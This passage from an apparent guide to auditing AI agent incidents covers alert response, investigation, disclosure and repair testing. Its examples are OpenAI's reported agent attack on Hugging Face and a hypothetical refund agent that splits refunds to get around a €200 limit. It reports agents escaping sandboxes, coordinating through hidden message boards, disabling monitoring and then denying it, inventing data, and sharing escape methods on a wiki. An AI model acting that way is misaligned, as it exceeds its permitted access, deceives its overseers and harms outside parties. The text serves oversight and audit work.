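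Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the common failure in several recent incidents "was that they weren't being monitored". His explanation fits 8 to 19 July, when OpenAI reports no alerts about its agents' attack. It doesn't fit 27 June, when more monitoring would have helped only if it had changed the decision to let the run continue.

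The auditor therefore has to examine the decision. She asks which written rule the on-call staff applied, what they knew about the earlier observation in May, and who could have overruled them. She also asks what they did about the message board after allowing the run to continue. If nobody restricted it, watched it or set a time to review the decision, staff learned something from the investigation but put no controls in place. She then checks whether the 5 July case refers to the 27 June one. Both involved Artifactory, so a search for that name should have returned both.

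Leaving the message board in place delayed the response and may also have influenced the model that later drove the attack. In a companion post, OpenAI explains that this was one of several research models it began training in May and June. According to the technical report, agents based on the model had been trained while the board and the internet access were available. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made Artifactory a more obvious choice in July. If so, the May observation was a warning about what the model was learning as well as about a gap in the network.

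### Containment in hours and in one hour

OpenAI's response on 19 July shows why the time after an alert matters. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43, gained full control of an underlying machine at 15:59, and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next day.

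The time of containment depends on what has to stop. At 17:37, responders had only begun to stop the runs. By 20 July, they had blocked new launches of the evaluation, disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. An auditor should define containment before calculating the time, and in this case might report the end of the active attack and the shutdown of the model separately.

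The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a much faster response to the incident in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The agents were working on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed, and they targeted real people and organisations. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team that ran the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI declared an incident and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had terminated every run and isolated the machines.

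| Interval | OpenAI, July attack | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First known action outside the permitted environment or scope to alert | About 11½ days, from 00:06 on 8 July to 12:03 on 19 July | Up to about three days, from 25 July to the morning of 28 July |
| Alert to human review | Not published | Minutes |
| Alert to shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes until responders began stopping the runs | Less than an hour until all runs had ended |

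The first OpenAI figure is measured from when the agents regained internet access, although the alert concerned later activity. The comparison of shutdown times also favours OpenAI, because its time is measured only until responders began work, while AISI's is measured until they had finished.

AISI had an easier decision than OpenAI, however. Data leaving through Tor and a malicious proposal on a public website are clear signs of trouble, while port sweeps may look ordinary during a test of hacking skills. AISI had at most 122 runs to stop, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's staff were also responding a week after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own incident, so they had good reason to take such activity seriously.

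AISI's figures come from its own account, which doesn't give the exact times of the alert and the shutdown. The hour between the two also leaves out the longest part of the exposure, which came before the alert. The evaluation started on 25 July, as OpenAI (2026) notes in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, and AISI dates the first unsanctioned behaviour to the same day. AISI admits that its monitoring caught this after the fact, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. An auditor would probably conclude that AISI responded effectively to the alert but took too long to detect the behaviour.

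### Hindsight and what responders knew

OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight is a reasonable defence of some of the decisions. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a large group of agents attacking another company on their own initiative. Some of the weaknesses that agents used in July were previously unknown. After the 5 July alert, responders found and repaired the weakness that had given the agents administrator rights, so they had some reason to think the problem was under control.

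The people who could have stopped the June run only needed to know that agents were doing things their environment was meant to prevent. They did not need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face. The team in May had seen disallowed internet access. On 27 June, responders knew about the message board and the movement through the network, and by the evening of 5 July they knew that Artifactory had been compromised at administrator level. Each of these findings could have justified a pause until someone had closed the route or established why the agents were communicating.

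It isn't clear that any one person knew all of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. In the technical report, OpenAI says only that one team saw instances of internet access, not that this team understood how the agents got it. The headline also goes further than OpenAI's own words, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

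Wijk and colleagues add some evidence about what OpenAI could have found in its records. They read the transcript of the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator rights, on 26 June. That agent noted in its reasoning that agents working on different tasks had made a bulletin board and were trying to help one another. Someone who read this transcript after the 27 June alert would have learned that the agents were cooperating across tasks. Several OpenAI researchers also told the reviewers that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The reviewers spoke to them after the attack, so this does not show how many of the researchers knew this in June.

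Wijk and colleagues state that the agreed scope of their review excluded OpenAI's investigation process and the effectiveness of its safeguards, so the review can't show whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision. OpenAI has also not published how many similar alerts its staff had investigated and found harmless. If port sweeps triggered an alert in every cyber evaluation, the alert alone was weak evidence, but the message board the responders found was much stronger evidence.

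On the published evidence, the target and scale of the attack were clear only in hindsight. However, responders had found a message board ten days before OpenAI restarted the evaluations, and leaders still did not know about it at the restart. The auditor should criticise the failure to pass on this finding more firmly than the judgement of whoever was on call, especially if they had no written rule for agents that communicate without permission.

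She can reduce her hindsight bias with a blind test. She gives experienced responders the 27 June file as it stood that day, mixed with files from alerts that led to nothing, and asks which runs they would stop. They must not know the outcome, and the case is so famous that she may have to change the names and some details. The warning was clear enough at the time if most of them would have stopped the run, unless they would also have stopped nearly all the harmless ones.

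### Pausing until someone can explain the alert

OpenAI has since changed what happens when responders are unsure. Under its plan, monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and the goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had been in force on 27 June and the alert had been rated severe, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop the run.

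OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it doesn't describe the test behind this claim. Responders had already received and investigated an alert in June, so an earlier page would have prevented the breach only if it had led them to pause the runs.

OpenAI was still building a tool to halt evaluations across the business, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answers a page, when it published the plan. It was also still defining which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause a run or approve its restart. An auditor needs the date each part came into use, because a control that was still only planned during the audit period could not have operated then.

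The retailer could adopt a similar rule for its refund agent, though every pause would make customers wait. If there were ten severe alerts a month and pauses averaged two hours, the agent would be unavailable for 20 hours a month, and staff would have to handle urgent refunds by hand. The auditor can test the rule by seeding an ambiguous violation at 03:00 on a Sunday and checking whether refunds stop on time. She should also examine alerts that analysts declared false in the last few minutes before the deadline, because the default pause gives busy staff a reason to close alerts before they understand them.

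## Checking investigations and repairs

Pausing an agent stops the violation, but the violation can recur as soon as staff switch the agent back on. While the agent is paused, someone has to find out what happened, why, and whether it also happened elsewhere, and then remove the cause. The auditor checks this work by trying to follow it from the records, as she did with the alerts.

### What an adequate investigation contains

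The table lists six things she looks for, with the evidence she would expect for the coffee machine.

| Part | What the auditor looks for | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved evidence | Copies from before anyone changed the system | Log, payment provider's list, refund tool's code and agent's prompt as they stood on 8 September |
| Sequence of events | A time and a record for each event | €260 refused at 14:05, €130 paid at 14:06 and again at 14:07 |
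| Similar events | A search with stated dates, systems and criteria | Every order since 11 May with more than €200 refunded and no approval |
| Cause | Evidence that the violation depended on it | Refund tool compares each payment with the limit separately |
| Affected parties | Who they were, and what the retailer told them and when | Finance director informed; no customer lost money or data |
| Repair | The change, its owner and a due date | Head of payments to have the refund tool changed by 9 November |

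A repair can destroy evidence. If a developer overwrites the refund tool's code, nobody can later repeat the violation on the old version. Routine deletion can also destroy evidence, so the retailer has to suspend it for every record connected with the case. Outsiders may demand that records be kept, but an organisation that waits for such a demand may already have deleted what it needs. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, a report by Fox Business, describes a warning that Republican state attorneys general sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the attack on Hugging Face.

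The search for similar events should look for the mechanism of the violation rather than its appearance. A search for pairs of €130 refunds would miss an order with four refunds of €60. The search should also cover the right dates. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI gave outside reviewers data on only one week of its agents' operation. Data from one week in July could not show what the agents had been doing in May and June. Such a limit is acceptable if the review states it and confines its conclusions to that week, but the organisation still has to search the other weeks itself.

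### Correct answers without evidence

An investigator can give the right answer without having evidence for it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested how often language models do this when they reconstruct an agent's actions from its log. They took 64 cases from saved runs of a simulated banking agent in the AgentDojo benchmark. They had asked the agent to name the inputs behind each tool call, using short labels such as "in-3".

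In one case, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing the label "in-3". The log shows that the bill contained this number, but not that "in-3" refers to the bill, unless someone has kept the table that links each label to a record.

Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read these logs. They had to find the earlier records that contained a given value, such as the account number, and then say which of those records the agent had cited. In symbols, the cited records are

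J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B},

where H is the set of earlier records that contain the value, B is the set of labels the agent cited, and m is the table that translates a label into a record. If H or B is empty, J is empty too, and the reader doesn't need the table. The reader also doesn't need it if the agent left out the citation altogether. These exceptions covered 36 of the 64 cases. In the other 28, a reader without the table should have answered that the evidence was insufficient.

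| Reader, in the 28 cases | Rightly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna without the table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna with the table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet without the table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet with the table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

The row for Luna with the table adds up to only 26 because a reader could also leave out a record or decline without good reason.

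Without the table, Sonnet found every record that contained the value in all 64 cases, so it had no trouble reading the log. It then guessed which record the agent had cited, and 22 of its 26 guesses were right. Scoring only correctness would have counted those 22 guesses as successes. Comparing the two models' answers would also have missed some of these, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer.

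The table increased the number of supported answers much more than the number of correct ones. Over all 64 cases, Sonnet's answers matched the full record 46 times without the table and 49 times with it. The number justified by the evidence Sonnet had, including cases where it rightly declined to answer, rose from 26 to 49. Replacing the labels with random ones, which give a reader less to guess from, was not a reliable substitute for the table. In the 28 cases, it reduced Luna's unsupported answers from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

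Even with the complete table, each model got 15 of the 64 answers wrong. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes, with or without the table. Investigators should use such a program to check a model's answers to questions of this kind.

The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so it doesn't show how often companies' logs lack such links. It also didn't test human investigators, who might guess less often or differently.

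Findings need evidence whatever those rates are, because a confirmed finding and a good guess can be worded identically. Suppose the retailer's investigator writes that the agent relied on the returns policy when it paid, but the log identifies the source only as "source 3". A reader of the report can't tell whether the investigator confirmed this or guessed it. Each finding therefore has to point to a record, and the retailer has to keep both that record and whatever links the reference to it. If any of these is missing, the investigator should mark the finding as unresolved, however plausible it is. The auditor can test this by choosing ten findings from the report and trying to open the record behind each one.

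### Why an explanation is not a cause

A citation with a preserved record shows what the agent said it relied on. As Yun and colleagues point out, it does not show that this input caused the action. The agent's account also did not appear to help the models read the log. When they received it along with the tool calls, Luna found the right records in 55 of the 64 cases, compared with 60 without it, and Sonnet in 63, compared with 64. These differences are too small to show that the account did harm.

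Agents also give false accounts. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an incident, discovered by OpenAI on 6 October 2026, in which an agent removed a program's link to a monitoring system and then told the user that it had not. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that invented earnings figures it could not obtain and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. An investigator can use an agent's explanation as a lead, but has to check it against other evidence. If the refund agent claims that it split the €260 because the customer had paid with two cards, the payment provider's records will show how many cards she used.

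Investigators can establish a cause by replaying the complaint on a test system and changing one thing at a time. Suppose the refund tool refuses a request with the message "amount too high for one refund", which might prompt the agent to split the refund into smaller amounts. They replay the complaint 20 times with this message and 20 times with "this order needs a supervisor's approval". If the agent splits the refund 14 times with the first message and once with the second, the wording almost certainly contributed.

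Investigators can read the refund tool's code to find out why it let the agent split the refund, but they may not learn why the agent tried. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for why agents had weakened its monitoring. Recording a cause as unknown is better than inventing one, but the repair must then work whatever the agent's reasons were.

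### OpenAI's search of 50 petabytes

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching its stored records for other things its agents should not have done. The review covers around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). AI systems running on roughly 7,000 specialised processors pick out possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence.

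By 26 September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. The review was still under way in early October, and OpenAI expected to notify more. OpenAI had found no other compromise as large or as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI expects the work to take months. Three months at the reported rate would cost at least $45 million.

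Searching this much data would be expensive at any time, so not all of that cost comes from searching late. But a later search has to cover everything the company has stored, and the people who understood each task may have moved on. A program can add up a week of the retailer's refunds by order in a few seconds. If the log had no order numbers and the retailer looked for split refunds only after a year, it would have to work out the order behind each refund from about three million records, and the agent would have kept splitting refunds in the meantime.

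The number of notices also depends on how many incidents the AI systems find in the first stage of the search. If they overlook an incident, no investigator sees it and the organisation concerned gets no notice. An auditor would therefore want people to check a random sample of the records that the AI systems did not flag.

### What a notice establishes

TechSpot explains that OpenAI sends notices even when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't prove that an agent hacked the recipient. OpenAI's documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* similarly explains that a flag from the monitoring OpenAI offers its customers means the agent's actions need review, but does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions.

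An auditor should separately count contact with a website, unauthorised access, access to non-public data, and harm. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechSpot reports that this was unauthorised access, but that the agents' contact with several other Australian government websites involved only public information.

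On 2 October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website without authorisation in June and obtained non-public historical data on bushfires. The website was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The access alone does not show that anyone was harmed.

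OpenAI discovered the New South Wales access on 29 September, about three months after it happened, and informed the state government after a 48-hour review. Almost all of the delay came before detection, so faster notification could have shortened it by two days at most.

In the Medicare case, the authorities heard in September about access that had taken place in June, a delay of at least two months. An auditor would split this delay at the date of discovery too. If the company found the access shortly before it sent the notice, its detection was slow. If it had known for weeks, it was slow to tell the people affected, and the auditor would ask who decided to wait.

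### The undisclosed wiki episode

Investigators can discover an incident and still fail to tell anyone affected. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) summarises their findings. OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used it to share answers to their test questions and ways of escaping from their isolated environments.

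| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | An agent writes to the wiki for the first time |
| June | A moderator notices the traffic and starts deleting posts; agents create backup pages |
| 21 June | Addresses on OpenAI's own network start browsing the wiki in the way a person would |
| 22 June | The agents' editing stops |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges that it had not publicly disclosed the episode |

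The timing is evidence, but not proof, that somebody at OpenAI found the posts and stopped the agents. If so, OpenAI knew about the episode for about eleven weeks before acknowledging it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept the episode hidden while they dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. A spokesperson replied that the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

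OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question" and had reported it in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, with the usual response procedure. It saw the wiki episode as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research.

That explains the silence but doesn't justify it, because the agents had affected an outsider, a moderator who was deleting their posts. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases, although The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The label on a case can determine whether anyone investigates it or informs the people affected, so an auditor should also look for violations in research notes,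 bug reports and complaints, and ask who chose the label.

The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. An auditor can check OpenAI's account against this record, which the company doesn't control.

### OpenAI's disclosure rules

On 16 September, OpenAI published the rules it had promised as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six incidents. Any employee can flag a possible case for the safety and alignment teams, who assess what happened, what remains unknown, and whether it affected anyone outside the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that reports go to senior safety and alignment leaders, and that OpenAI may disclose a case before it has finished investigating or reducing the problem.

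Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The third track, for large investigations, has no fixed timetable and covers complex cases, particularly those involving third parties. The attack on Hugging Face would have been on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The cases most likely to affect outsiders therefore have no publication deadline.

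The rules are voluntary, and OpenAI's staff decide which cases to publish. An auditor could still test the rules with a list of every flagged case, including its track and dates. She would look especially for cases that staff moved to the slow track shortly before a deadline, and would distinguish the date of an incident from the date someone noticed it. The Indian Express dates one of the first six incidents to October 2025, while OpenAI describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months. Both could be true if staff noticed the incident months after it happened.

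### Verifying that a repair works

A closed ticket shows only that somebody considers the repair finished. A developer may have written the new code without releasing it, or released it on only some of the servers. The auditor first confirms that the change is live by comparing the version running on each server with the version that contains the change. She then tries to reproduce the original violation to test the repair.

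OpenAI similarly tested its new safeguards by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original attack. This is good evidence that the new monitoring detects that attack, but developers can easily build a monitor that catches a case they already know.

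A new case is therefore a harder test. In September, a model in training reached the internet by a different route, through a fault in the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitoring flagged this only after the model had used the route, but within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

A repair may also block one route and leave another open. OpenAI's timeline shows that after the company rebuilt Artifactory in July, agents got back onto the internet by making Artifactory's remote-repository service send requests for them. They set up their new message board with a file-sharing method that required no login. Testers who repeated only the June attack would have missed both routes, so they would also have had to try other ways to reach the internet and leave messages.

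### A repaired refund tool and an open route

The retailer could make the same mistake. On 9 November, a developer releases a new version of the refund tool that adds up all refunds on an order and refuses any unapproved refund that would bring the total above €200. But the gift-voucher tool, which the retailer approved in October, can also cancel an unused voucher and pay its value to the customer's card through the same payment provider. The new check is inside the refund tool, so it does not count these payouts.

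The auditor uses test orders whose cards belong to the retailer. For each order, she adds up the money that reaches the card, whichever tool sent it.

| Test on a €260 order | Result it should give | After the first repair | After the second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two refunds of €130 | Second refused | Second refused | Second refused |
| €150, then €60 the next day | Second refused | Second refused | Second refused |
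| Four refunds of €60 | Fourth refused | Fourth refused | Fourth refused |
| €130 refund, then a €130 voucher paid out to the card | Payout refused | Both paid | Payout refused |
| €180 refund | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| €260 refund with a supervisor's approval | Paid | Paid | Paid |

The fourth test shows that the first repair failed. The customer still receives €260 without approval, although the refund tool works as its developer intended. The second repair moves the check into the retailer's payment service, which sends every payment to the provider and can add up payments requested by different tools. The retailer also rewrites the approval rule to cover all money returned on an order. The last two tests confirm that the repair has not blocked legitimate refunds.

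Two more tests are worth adding. She repeatedly sends two €130 refunds at the same moment, because each call might read the order's total before the other has changed it. She also gives the agent the original complaint and lets it decide what to do, since it may try a route that isn't on the list.

### Watching for recurrence

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so the retailer also has to watch the live system. The length of that period should depend on how often the violation used to occur. If it happened λ times a week and the repair changed nothing, the chance of seeing none in t weeks would be

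P = e^(−λt).

If a repair has no effect, the chance of seeing no recurrence in t weeks falls to about 5% when t = 3 ÷ λ, where λ is the average number of events per week before the repair. Suppose the search for similar events found 12 split refunds in the 24 weeks before the repair, so λ = 0.5. The retailer then needs six weeks without a recurrence. A repair that only halved the rate would still produce six weeks without one about 22% of the time, so twelve weeks would be safer.

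The calculation assumes that the agent still receives about as many complaints about expensive products as before. If the retailer stopped selling coffee machines in November, a December without split refunds would be weak evidence that the repair worked. The auditor therefore also counts how often the agent could have split a refund, for example after a refund above €200 was refused.

She takes the payments from the provider's list and adds them up by order. If the retailer had stopped after the first repair and watched only the refund tool's log, an order with a €130 refund and a €130 voucher payout would have looked like a single small refund. The retailer would have recorded twelve weeks without a violation while the agent kept exceeding the limit.

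If the violation returns, the retailer should reopen the original case instead of starting a new one. Otherwise, it will count two successful repairs where there was one failure. The investigators also have to reconsider the cause. They had found that the refund tool did not add up refunds, but the wider fault was that nothing added up all the money returned on an order. The observation period starts again when the second repair goes live.

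The retailer should write down beforehand what will reopen the case, and define it by the result rather than the tool. A suitable condition is "The customer receives more than €200 on one order without approval, by any route." If the condition covered only payments made with the refund tool, an unapproved voucher payout above €200 would not reopen the case.
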